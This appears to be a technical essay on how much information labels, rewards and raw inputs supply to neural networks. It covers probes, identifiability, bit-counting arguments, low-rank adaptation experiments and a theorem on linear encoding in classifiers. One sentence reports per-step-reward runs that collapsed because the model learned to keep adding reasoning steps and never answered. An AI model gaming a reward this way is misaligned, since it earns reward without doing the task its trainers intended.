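# What supervised and reward signals can and cannot determine about learned representations

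## Training signals, representations, and what it means for one to determine the other

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task by adjusting a large set of internal numbers until its outputs score well on examples. The score comes from a training signal, which can carry very little information. Suppose a network is trained on photographs labeled "animal" or "not animal", and one of them shows a brown dog asleep on a lawn. The label doesn't describe the brown fur, the sleeping pose or the lawn. To score well on new photographs, the network has to detect something that separates animals from everything else, and fur is an obvious candidate. Pose seems unhelpful, since a sleeping dog and a running dog get the same label. The lawn is not part of the dog, but if most of the animals in the collection stand on grass, then grass predicts the label. For each of these features, we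 can ask whether the network has to learn about it, whether it is free to, and whether it does in practice. Each question needs its own kind of evidence.

### How a network learns from a signal

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of adjustable weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, which gives the list for the next layer. The first list is the photograph's pixel values, and the last is the output, here a probability that the photograph shows an animal. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) defines the representation of an input at a given layer as the list that arrives at that layer. More loosely, a representation is the pattern of internal activations that a network produces for an input.

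We can split the network near its end into an encoder followed by a readout. The encoder, h, turns a photograph x into a representation h(x). The readout, c, is a single linear map from h(x) to a score, so the whole network computes c(h(x)). A fixed formula then converts the score into a probability.

Training on labels is called supervised learning. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) illustrates it with almost the same case, a collection of images labeled "cat" and "non-cat". A loss function expresses the gap between output and label as one number. A common choice for two-way labels is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.3 when it is 0.1, which is a confident mistake. Gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight in every layer would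 lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next photographs.

In self-supervised learning, a program computes the target from the input, so no person has to provide it. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes this as a pretext task on unlabelled data, such as training an encoder to give similar representations to two differently cropped or coloured versions of one image. Language models learn by predicting a missing or upcoming word. Image generators, as Rothschild explains, learn from pictures to which a program has added random noise. The network's target is the noise, which can be as large as the picture.

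Rewards sit at the other extreme. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes an agent that interacts with an environment step by step. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action by a rule called its policy; the environment responds with a new observation and a reward, which is a number and may well be zero. One run from start to finish is an episode. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, the sum of rewards from the current step onward:

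G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return. A sparse reward arrives rarely, typically once, at the end of an episode. Rothschild gives the example of chess, where the agent gets a win or a loss after a long sequence of moves, with no indication of which moves were good. One remedy is to train a network to predict the eventual result from each position, using its own predictions at later positions as targets. This corrects the weights at every move, although each game still provides only one actual result.

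### What a representation contains, and what a probe can show

The latent variables of a photograph are the factors that produced it, such as the kind of animal, its pose, the colour of its coat, the light and the ground. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) write these variables as a list z and the photograph as x = g(z), where g is a fixed function that the network never has direct access to. The probability of each label also depends on z, but not necessarily on all of it. In one of their two set-ups, the label depends on z only through a compressed measurement with fewer dimensions than z. "Animal" is a coarse label in this sense because it covers many kinds of input that anyone could tell apart. For example, coat colour can vary a great deal without changing the label.

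An encoder can preserve a latent variable in a form that is hard to recover. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) describe this in terms of how much a representation entangles and hides the factors behind the data. For example, pose might lie along one direction in the activations, or it might exist only as a complicated function of all of them.

To look for pose in a representation, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. In the standard method, described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a researcher freezes a network already trained on its own task and records its activations at one layer for a set of photographs. The researcher then labels each photograph "standing", "lying" or "running" and trains the probe, a separate classifier, to predict the label from the activations. If the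 probe does well on new photographs, a classifier of that kind can read pose from that layer.

The pose is already in the raw pixels, and a powerful enough probe could find it without an encoder. Success with such a probe therefore shows that the encoder has not destroyed the information, but is little evidence of whether the encoder has made it easier to extract. A weak probe, on the other hand, misses information that is present in an awkward form. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a standing disagreement between researchers who want minimal probes, so that success can be credited to the representation, and researchers who want the most expressive probe available. Much of this disagreement goes away once researchers specify what the probe is for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present,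 whether a linear map can decode it, and how complex a decoder it requires. The best probe for one of these purposes can be a poor one for another.

A probe can also learn its task from the probing data with little help from the network. To check for this, Belinkov describes giving the probe a second task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorising, and subtracting its accuracy on that task from its accuracy on the real one. Another check is to run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low accuracy can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is not expressive enough.

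Suppose the probe passes all these checks. It still leaves open whether the network uses what the probe found, and a construction in Sevetlidis (2026), *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, makes the gap exact. Start with a network c(h(x)). Append to its representation any further quantity q(x), say the colour of the ground, and give the readout zero weight on the new entry:

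new representation: (h(x), q(x))
new readout: c(u, v) = c(u)

Every output is the same as before, so the loss is the same on any data. A probe can now recover ground colour perfectly, even though ground colour doesn't affect any answer. Something similar can happen unintentionally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access.

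Showing that a network uses information it represents requires an intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend selectively removing or altering the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. They add that a change in behaviour shows that a component matters but not what it does, because other parts of the network can respond to the damage.

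### Three senses of "determine"

The claim that a label determines a representation, or fails to, can now take three different meanings.

The claim that a training signal determines a representation can be about the information the signal supplies. A two-way label, for example, carries at most one bit per photograph, whichever network is trained on it.

Saying that a training signal determines a representation can also be a claim about what every best-fitting network must share. The signal requires a variable to be encoded if every network that reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data encodes it. If only some of these networks do, the signal doesn't determine whether the variable is encoded. Researchers call a representation identifiable when the training objective and its assumptions fix it up to a stated class of harmless changes, such as a linear map that the readout can undo.

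Under this reading, training signals are better at determining what information a representation must include than what it must exclude. The ground-colour construction shows that, wherever a network has room for an unused entry, a perfect score does not imply a representation free of background. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that what a representation must include depends on the loss as well as the labels. For example, one blurry photograph might have a 0.55 chance of the label "animal" and another a 0.95 chance. If the score counts only right and wrong answers, "animal" is the best answer to both, and an optimal network may represent them identically. If the score is the logarithmic loss described above, the best outputs are 0.55 and 0.95, so every optimal network must represent the two photographs differently.

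*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that any two optimal solutions give the same representation up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation also matches the latent variables that generated the data. A network could meet only the first condition if it arrived at the same activations on every run but each unit mixed pose with lighting, so that nobody could read either variable off a single unit.

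Finally, the claim can concern what training produces with a given architecture, dataset, starting weights and optimiser. Inductive bias is whatever makes training produce one solution rather than another that is equally good. A lawn detector may be unnecessary for the best fit, yet every trained network could contain one because grass is an easy texture for that architecture to learn. Conversely, the optimum may require a distinction that a network trained on a finite dataset never learns.

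Arguments become confused when they switch from one sense of "determine" to another. For example, "One bit per photograph is too little to fix a rich representation" moves from the amount of information in the signal to a prediction about trained networks. That prediction requires that the best-fitting networks include some with impoverished representations and that training finds one of those, but the bit count establishes neither. Conversely, finding pose in an animal classifier with a probe does not show that the labels required it, because the network had another source of pose information.

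### A thin signal on a rich input

That source is the photograph. Every label arrives attached to one, and the photograph enters the computation whole.

Information theory gives a compact way to write this. Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the representation, and let I(X; Z) stand for the mutual information between X and Z, the number of bits that one carries about the other. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of self-supervised learning, separates the part of I(X; Z) that is relevant to the label from the part that is not. When the network computes Z from X alone, the split is:

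I(X; Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(X; Z | Y)

The term I(Y; Z) measures how much information the representation carries about the label, and for a two-way label it cannot exceed one bit. The remaining term measures how much the representation carries about the photograph beyond the label, such as pose, coat and lawn. The label does not limit this term, so a network that learns from one-bit labels may carry thousands of bits about each photograph, or almost none.

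The same asymmetry appears in the arithmetic of a single training step. For one linear layer with weights W and a squared-error loss, Saha and colleagues derive the gradient

∇L = (Wx − y)xᵀ = δxᵀ

where y is the target and δ is the error. With a single output, δ is one number. It sets the size of the step and whether the weights move toward the input or away from it, and everything else about the step comes from x. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, and a one-bit label moves the weight on every value that is not zero.

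A toy version with three inputs shows how this affects the lawn. The inputs measure fur, legs and grass, and the dog photograph scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 on them. All weights start at zero, so the output is 0. The target is 1, which makes the error −1. A step at a learning rate of 0.1 sets the weights to 0.08, 0.06 and 0.09. The grass weight grows the most because the grass input is the largest. The next example is an empty lawn, with inputs 0, 0 and 0.9 and target 0. The output is 0.081, and the step lowers the grass weight to about 0.083 and leaves the other two unchanged. Many empty lawns would lower the grass weight further. A collection without any empty lawns would never supply this correction, even if all its labels were accurate.

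Over a collection of examples, the gradient is an average of the inputs weighted by their errors, as *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (2018) explains. Saha and colleagues show that the formula also holds for any fully connected layer, where x is the representation the layer receives and δ is the error passed back from the layer above. The role of the input is even clearer when the labels contain no information about the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) prove in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that training on such labels still aligns the principal components of the weights, their main directions of variation, with those of the data.

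The structure of the inputs can determine whether a network learns the labelling rule at all. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, model each input as a combination of patterns from a fixed dictionary. The label depends only on how many patterns from a small relevant subset are present; the rest are background. When each relevant pattern correlates with the label, a two-layer network trained by gradient descent provably reaches any desired accuracy. It first finds rough versions of the useful features, then sharpens them, and then fits a classifier on top. Shi and colleagues then keep the same family of labelling rules but remove the structure from the inputs, so that every pattern appears independently with probability one half. In that setting, no efficient algorithm that learns from statistical averages over the data, a class that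 includes ordinary mini-batch gradient descent, can do even slightly better than chance across that family. The first result concerns only the patterns that determine the label, so it leaves open whether the network also retains information about the background patterns.

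## How many bits labels, rewards and raw inputs supply

Counting the bits in a training signal is much easier than working out what the best fit requires or what training produces. Researchers have made such counts for decades, usually to argue that labels and rewards carry too little information to train a large network. The counts are mostly sound, but they support a weaker conclusion.

### The counting argument

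The best-known version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning. LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, quotes Hinton's 2014 wording and adds that Hinton had been making the argument since the late 1970s. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the adjustable connections between neurons, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds. To pin down every connection separately, experience would have to supply

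10¹⁴ / 10⁹ = 10⁵

constraints per second. Sight, hearing and touch might manage that, but labels could not. Suppose a teacher named one object every second, day and night, from a list of 1,000 names. Each name carries at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so a lifetime of naming would supply 10¹⁰ bits, or one bit for every 10,000 connections. Hinton concluded that most learning must be unsupervised, meaning that the brain learns by modelling its sensory input.

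Labels might still supply enough bits if the weights are highly redundant, so that a few choices determine a great many of them.

Hinton (2005) applies the same reasoning to evolution, arguing that it suffers from an information bottleneck because fitness is a single number, while a learning algorithm that uses gradients can draw on millions of bits per second. *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* (Hinton, 2006) limits the information a label provides per training case to the logarithm of the number of classes. Hinton's remedy was to train the layers one at a time on images without labels, and to use the labels only for gentle adjustments at the end. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, this reduced the error rate to about 1.12%, compared with 1.6% for the best published result from ordinary training with random starting weights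 under the same restrictions. The unsupervised stage clearly helped, but ordinary training had already produced a network that was right on more than 98% of new digits, using labels that, with ten classes, supply at most 3.3 bits each, or about 200,000 bits for the whole collection.

Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, extended the comparison to rewards. In a 2016 talk recounted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, he described intelligence as a cake in which unsupervised learning is the bulk, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. In the 2017 slides, he estimates that a reward supplies a few bits for some samples, a label supplies 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting part of the input, such as the next frames of a video, supplies millions. He concludes that the more information we ask a machine to predict, the larger the machine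 can be.

A simple calculation gives a figure in the millions: a small colour photograph has 150,528 values at 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. The photograph contains less information than that, because neighbouring pixels largely predict one another. Much of what remains is detail that nobody needs, such as the position of each blade of grass on a lawn. The slides include the warning "these are unreliable bits". In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, LeCun (2022) repeats the same numbers under the newer name of self-supervised learning, then argues for networks that can drop irrelevant details of the input instead of having to predict them all.

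### What one answer or one reward can reveal

LeCun's figures are round numbers for whole kinds of training. The information in a particular answer depends on what the network already expected. If the network gave the correct answer probability p, then seeing that answer supplies

−log₂ p bits.

One bit halves the possibilities. Singling out an answer with probability 1/8 takes three halvings, so the answer carries 3 bits. This number of bits is the logarithmic loss from the animal classifier, in base 2.

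A pass/fail reward works differently. The network produces an answer, which is right with probability p, and learns only whether it passed. A pass carries −log₂ p bits and happens with probability p. A fail carries −log₂(1 − p) bits and happens the rest of the time. The average is the entropy of the reward:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When the probability of a pass is p = 0.001, a pass supplies about 10 bits, but it happens only once in a thousand attempts, so it adds 0.01 bits to the average. The other 999 attempts are fails, which the network expected, and each supplies 0.0014 bits. The reward therefore supplies about 0.011 bits per attempt on average, while the right answer would supply 9.97, roughly 870 times as much. At p = 0.5, the reward and the right answer each supply one bit.

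| Chance of a right answer, p | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

On average, the correct answer supplies at least as much information as the reward, since anyone who knows the answer can work out whether a guess passed. The reward has the larger figure in the last row because the middle column gives the surprise only for the case where the likely answer turned out to be correct, while the right-hand column averages over passes and fails. If there are only two possible answers and the network's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are accurate, seeing the answer also supplies 0.47 bits on average. With more than two possible answers, it usually supplies more than the reward.

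The top rows matter most for an untrained network. A language model that picks at random from 100,000 possible next words has p = 0.00001. If each tenfold rise in p takes about as much computation as the one before, such a model would spend most of its training where rewards supply almost no information. This is why reinforcement learning works best when something else has already raised the pass rate. Engineers can start from a model that has learned from text or order the tasks from easy to hard. In games, they can have the agent play a copy of itself, which keeps its chance of winning near one half.

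### Bits per token in language models

The same language model learns first from raw text and then from rewards. In pretraining, it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, throughout a huge body of text. Later, during reinforcement learning, it writes a long solution to a problem and receives one reward at the end.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information per token pretraining and reinforcement learning can supply. Identifying one token from a typical vocabulary takes at most about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 for most of pretraining, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. A pass/fail reward on a 10,000-token solution supplies at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. If an agent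 writes a million tokens before receiving the reward, the maximum is 0.000001 bits per token. These maximums are about 30,000 and 3 million times lower than the 3 bits per token in pretraining.

Ord checks the pretraining figure against the size of GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, GPT-4 could store 3 bits per token, which matches the pretraining figure, but probably by coincidence. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites experiments in which networks could store only about 2 bits per parameter, which would give GPT-4 room for 0.2 bits per token. Even at that rate, pretraining supplies thousands of times more information per token than reinforcement learning.

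Ord stresses that these are ceilings, and a model may learn much less than they allow. Partial credit could raise the ceiling for rewards. Ord guesses that, because rewards supply so few bits, reinforcement learning will make models very good at the tasks they train on but won't give them the many unplanned abilities that came with pretraining.

Ord also concedes that bits differ in value. Whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment almost never is. This concession weakens the inefficiency argument more than Ord allows. Pretraining trains a model to predict everything in its text, and only a small fraction of that is relevant to a task such as solving equations. A reward for solving equations supplies few bits, but they are all about that task.

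*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) suggests how reinforcement learning singles out the features that help a model reach correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. The signal doesn't distinguish the tokens that carry the reasoning from incidental phrasing, so the model has to learn both. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem. Features that help it reach the answer correlate with the reward, while other features vary independently of it. Over many fresh samples, the signal for the useful features adds up and the signal for the others cancels out.

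Both arguments can be right. Ord's arithmetic explains why nobody teaches a network English with pass/fail rewards alone, and the aiming argument explains why a model that already knows English and algebra can improve quickly from a few rewards.

### Fitting what a reward teaches into a small update

If rewards supply so few bits, a small set of adjustable numbers ought to hold everything a model learns from them. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each grid of weights W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

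W′ = W + BA

The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. At rank 1, 8,192 trainable numbers determine every change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of nearly 17 million weights.

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each and a reward for a correct answer. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, almost ten times as many, and it reached the same peak accuracy as training all of the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind once training exhausted their capacity, which happened sooner at lower ranks.

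Thinking Machines Lab had predicted the result for rewards from the form of the training step. In policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, each update is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends on the text the model wrote, and the number, called the advantage, measures how far the reward was above or below average. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so the update can't carry more information about the reward than the advantage does. The gradient δxᵀ for a network with a single output has the same structure. The company notes that the limit may hold only for policy gradients. An agent that also learned to predict its observations could extract much more information from each episode.

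Morris and colleagues shrank the update much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the main directions in which the frozen weights vary and combines them using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only a few coefficients, which many layers share. With 13 coefficients of 16 bits each, the update takes 26 bytes, or 208 bits. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, with four attempts per problem and three passes through the set, which gave 90,000 rewards. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% with supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 coefficients.

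The 76% baseline is questionable. The paper's results table lists 88.2% for this model before training and 76.0% for its smaller 3-billion-parameter relative. Starting from 88.2%, the gain is under four points instead of fifteen, and the supervised result of 83% is a drop. The untrained scores in the table come from another group's paper, so the two baselines may reflect different ways of running the test, but the headline improvement is uncertain either way.

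The same table has better evidence from harder problems. The average score on six mathematics tests is 40.3 with no training, 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the full gain, although the untrained and fully trained scores also come from the other paper.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve word problems, and that the 208 bits only changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. When Morris and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, the source of the training text differed as well as the number of bits. Supervised fine-tuning used worked solutions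 from the dataset, while reinforcement learning used text the model had written. They acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently, so some of the gap between 83% and 91% could be due to the source of the text.

Gernitis (2026), in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project, tested whether denser rewards need larger adapters, as they should if the number of bits sets the size of the update. The project trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a reward for the final answer, for every reasoning step, or for every token, the last by comparison with a larger model. Rank-1 adapters did about as well as full training in all three cases. With one reward per answer, their accuracy was 55.0%, against 55.3% for full training, and with one per token it was 42.7% against 42.0%. With one per step, the best scores were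 46.7% and 48.3%, but every such run then collapsed because the model had learned to keep adding steps without ever giving an answer.

The runs were short. Each used 1,600 solutions of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million rewarded tokens. A rank-1 adapter on this model has around a million parameters, so even the densest reward may not have filled the adapter's capacity. The result still weakens the argument based on rank-1 adapters. If they suffice for both sparse and dense rewards, their success with sparse rewards is poor evidence that they succeeded because the rewards were sparse.

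An improvement that takes few bits to store can still be hard to find by training on sparse rewards. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher model with no limit on the size of the update. They then trained a student's TinyLoRA adapter on token-by-token feedback from the teacher and rounded the adapter's coefficients to five possible values. The final update to Qwen3.5-4B took up a few kilobytes. When they skipped the teacher and trained an update of the same size directly on the sparse rewards, the accuracy they could guarantee fell by about 15% on average.

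The guarantee comes from counting possible models. A few kilobytes can specify only a limited number of them, so if one scores well on about 500,000 training problems, it is unlikely to have done so by chance. The small number of bits is an advantage here because it limits how many models training could have returned, and so how much it could have memorised. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy on new problems from the same source was 9% to 51% above the model's accuracy before training.

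### The counting argument on ImageNet

The standard ImageNet training set contains about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each label carries at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so together the labels carry at most about 12.8 million bits. Repeated passes through the photographs add none, since the labels don't change. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has roughly 25 million weights, so the labels supply at most about half a bit per weight. A computer typically uses 32 bits to store each weight.

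ResNet-50 learns from ImageNet, and its features are useful for other visual tasks, even though the labels don't supply a separate constraint for every weight.

In a more extreme case, described in AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2022), Hinton trained a digit classifier with the same ratio of connections to experiences as the brain. If each eye fixation counts as one experience, a person has about 10 billion in a lifetime, and the brain has about 10,000 connections for each. At that ratio, a network trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST has around half a billion parameters. The labels supply about 200,000 bits, or one for every 2,500 parameters. The network worked, which Hinton explains by saying that it soon makes no errors on the training images and then stops learning. He finds it "very weird" that a network large enough to fit random labels still finds the real structure when the labels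 are real.

The counting argument wrongly assumes that labels have to specify the weights one by one. Suppose we fix the photographs, the architecture, the starting weights and the order of the examples. The trained network then depends only on the labels, so n bits of labels can lead to at most 2ⁿ different networks. A single bit selects between at most two networks, but it doesn't limit how much either one contains. Each can have 25 million weights and an elaborate representation of fur, legs and pose.

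The same holds at full scale. ResNet-50's weights take up about 800 million bits of storage, so there are 2 to the power of 800 million possible settings. Once everything else is fixed, the labels can steer training to at most 2 to the power of 12.8 million of them. Which settings those are depends on the other ingredients, including the images, which come to about 1.5 trillion bits before compression and enter every update to the weights. The labels therefore do not need to set the weights independently, which is the exception Hinton allowed for, because the images, the architecture and the starting point already tie the weights together. Hinton wrote in 2006 that the images would mainly determine the features and the labels only slightly. He was describing networks with an unsupervised first stage, but images also shape the weights when every training step uses a label.

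The same bound applies to rewards. If the random choices in training are fixed in advance, 320,000 pass/fail rewards can lead to at most 2 to the power of 320,000 different models, each of which keeps nearly everything learned in pretraining.

A signal that supplies few bits cannot make fine distinctions between representations. If two networks label every photograph correctly but only one represents the animal's pose, no number of further labels of the same kind will favour either network. The architecture, the images and the optimiser determine which representation is learned.

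## What a perfectly fitted classifier must represent

Some properties of a representation don't depend on the architecture or the optimiser, because every network that fits the labels perfectly has them. Zhou and Klindt derive these properties for classifiers whose labels follow a particular statistical form, using only logarithms and some linear algebra.

### From correct probabilities to a linear map

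In Zhou and Klindt's model, n latent variables z produce each photograph. Every class y has its own list of n weights, w\*_y, and a photograph's score for that class is the weighted sum w\*_y·z. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over all classes k:

p(y | z) = exp(w\*_y·z) / Σₖ exp(w\*_k·z)

If we stack the weights into a matrix W\*, with one row per class, the class probabilities are softmax(W\*z). Such labels are log-linear because the log of the ratio between any two class probabilities is a weighted sum of the latents. The asterisk means that W\* is part of the world rather than something the network learns.

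Zhou and Klindt assume that the function g, which turns the latents into the photograph, is continuous and invertible, so the photograph determines z. Let h(z) be the list of m activations in the network's last layer, and let U be the readout, again with one row per class. The network's output is then softmax(Uh(z)).

With unlimited data, the average logarithmic loss splits into two parts. One is the uncertainty about the label that remains even for someone who knows z, and no network can reduce it. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between the true and predicted probabilities that is zero only when they are equal. If the last layer is wide enough, some network brings this gap to zero, so every network with the lowest possible loss must do so too. For any two classes a and b, such a network has the correct ratio between their probabilities. When we take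 logarithms, the softmax denominators cancel and leave

(u_a − u_b)·h(z) = (w\*_a − w\*_b)·z

This equation fixes only the differences between scores, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax. We can remove that ambiguity by centring, which means subtracting the average row from U and the average row from W\*. No probability changes, but both sets of scores now add up to zero, so they can no longer differ by a constant:

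Uh(z) = W\*z

To get from the scores back to the layer, we split the activations into two parts. Some changes to the activations leave every score as it was. These changes make up the null space of U, and v(z) is the part of h(z) that lies in it. A fixed linear map recovers the other part from the scores. Since the scores are linear in z, that part is linear in z as well:

h(z) = Az + v(z), with UA = W\* and Uv(z) = 0

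The loss doesn't constrain v(z), which can be zero, a clean copy of the coat colour, or a complicated function of every latent. Sevetlidis's unused entry for ground colour is one example. The term Az is more surprising, since a network could in principle encode the relevant latents in many nonlinear ways. But the linear readout can't undo a nonlinear code, so the encoder has to encode the relevant latents linearly by the last layer.

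### An example with two classes

Suppose photographs vary in three latents, where z₁ is the amount of visible fur, z₂ is the visibility of the legs and z₃ is coat colour, which doesn't affect the label. Suppose also that the log-odds of "animal", the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "not animal", is 2z₁ + z₂. The photographs with latents (1, 0, 5) and (0, 2, −3) both have log-odds of 2, or a probability of about 0.88. A last layer with a single unit equal to 2z₁ + z₂ fits the labels perfectly, and its activation is the same for both photographs, even though they differ in all three latents.

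A photograph at (1, 1, 5) has log-odds of 3 and a probability of about 0.95. Under the logarithmic loss, every optimal last layer must distinguish it from the one at (1, 0, 5). Labels that carry at most one bit per photograph can therefore determine a continuous quantity. The precision comes from averaging over an unlimited number of labelled photographs.

The perfect fit determines the combination 2z₁ + z₂ but neither z₁ nor z₂ separately. Even if a network encodes both, putting them on separate units does not lower the loss.

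### How many directions the labels fix

Zhou and Klindt write n′ for the rank of the centred W\*, which is the number of independent latent directions that affect the label probabilities. After centring, the K rows of W\* sum to zero, so any row can be computed from the other K − 1. K classes can therefore fix at most K − 1 directions of the last layer.

Two classes fix at most one direction. Four classes could fix all three latents in the example if their scores weight the latents differently enough. But extra classes don't always fix more directions. Three classes with scores −s, 0 and s, where s = 2z₁ + z₂, still fix only one.

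ImageNet's 1,000 classes fix at most 999 directions in a classifier's last hidden layer. In ResNet-50 that layer has 2,048 units, so the labels leave at least 1,049 directions unconstrained, even at a perfect fit. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16 it has only 768 units, so the labels could in principle fix every direction.

If a layer has fewer than n′ units, no readout can reproduce all the label probabilities, and Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder is then nonlinear, barring coincidences among the weights. Their proof assumes that the best encoder is linear and derives a contradiction. With so few units, some direction in the latents must change the label probabilities but not the activations. Along that direction from the origin, the activations stay at zero, so the network predicts equal probabilities for all classes. If the encoder is optimal, no small local change to the activations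 can lower the loss, and along this line that requires every row of the readout to be identical. But the network would then predict equal probabilities for every photograph, giving it a higher loss than even a crude linear encoder.

Zhou and Klindt compared a linear encoder with a small nonlinear network at widths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, using labels that had 64 classes and depended on eight directions. Below eight units, the nonlinear encoder came closer to the true probabilities at every width and for all three latent distributions they tried. From eight units up, both encoders matched the probabilities almost exactly. So a linear probe may fail to find a latent that the labels depend on when the layer is too narrow.

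### From mixtures to single latents

Even when the layer is wide enough, Az typically mixes several latents in each unit. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of extra assumptions under which the individual latents can be recovered.

One set adds an energy cost to non-negative activations. The latents are also non-negative, and each class sets their average sizes. The layer has exactly as many units as there are latents, and the labels depend on all of them. Among the perfectly fitted networks, training must then pick the one with the smallest average squared activation, while holding the total variation within classes fixed so that the activations can't all shrink to zero. Consider a unit equal to az₁ + bz₂. Neither a nor b can be negative, or some photographs would produce a negative activation. The unit's average squared activation is

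a²E[z₁²] + b²E[z₂²] + 2abE[z₁z₂]

where E denotes an average over photographs. The last term is an extra cost of mixing, and it disappears if each unit encodes only one latent. The cheapest network therefore has one unit per latent, up to the order and scale of the units.

Training reached this solution slowly in simulations with five latents and 100 classes. Zhou and Klindt scored each run by the average correlation between latents and their matched units, where 1 means a perfect match. Only three of ten runs reached 0.90 within a million updates without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but all ten did with a weight decay of 0.03. Some of the theorem's assumptions mattered more than others. Under the same weight decay, allowing negative activations lowered the average score only from 0.994 to 0.968, but giving the latents random signs lowered it to 0.049.

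The other route uses sparsity, the assumption that at most k of the n latents are non-zero in any photograph. In the two-class example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) have one active latent each but the same log-odds, so a single direction can't distinguish them. Two photographs with k active latents each can differ in up to 2k latents. If no such difference maps to zero, the relevant part of the last layer is different for every possible photograph, and a decoder can recover all n latents by finding the sparsest list that would produce the activations. This requires at least 2k directions, and so at least 2k + 1 classes.

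Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 latents, of which one to three were active at a time, and labels that depended on eight directions. A decoder that exploited sparsity recovered all 16 latents almost perfectly from eight units. Ordinary linear regression explained only about half of their variation, as expected with eight directions for 16 latents. When the decoder had to discover the latents without seeing their true values, the average correlation was about 0.86 with one active latent and lower with more. The K − 1 bound therefore limits how many directions in the layer the labels fix, but a decoder can sometimes recover more latents than that from them.

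Nobody knows the true latents of real photographs, so Zhou and Klindt could only test an indirect prediction on them. If individual units recover individual latents, the most selective units in one network should have close counterparts in others. This held in all twelve comparisons among four vision networks. The corresponding correlations between neurons in two macaques were positive (0.16 and 0.14) but not statistically significant.

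### Where the latents enter the argument

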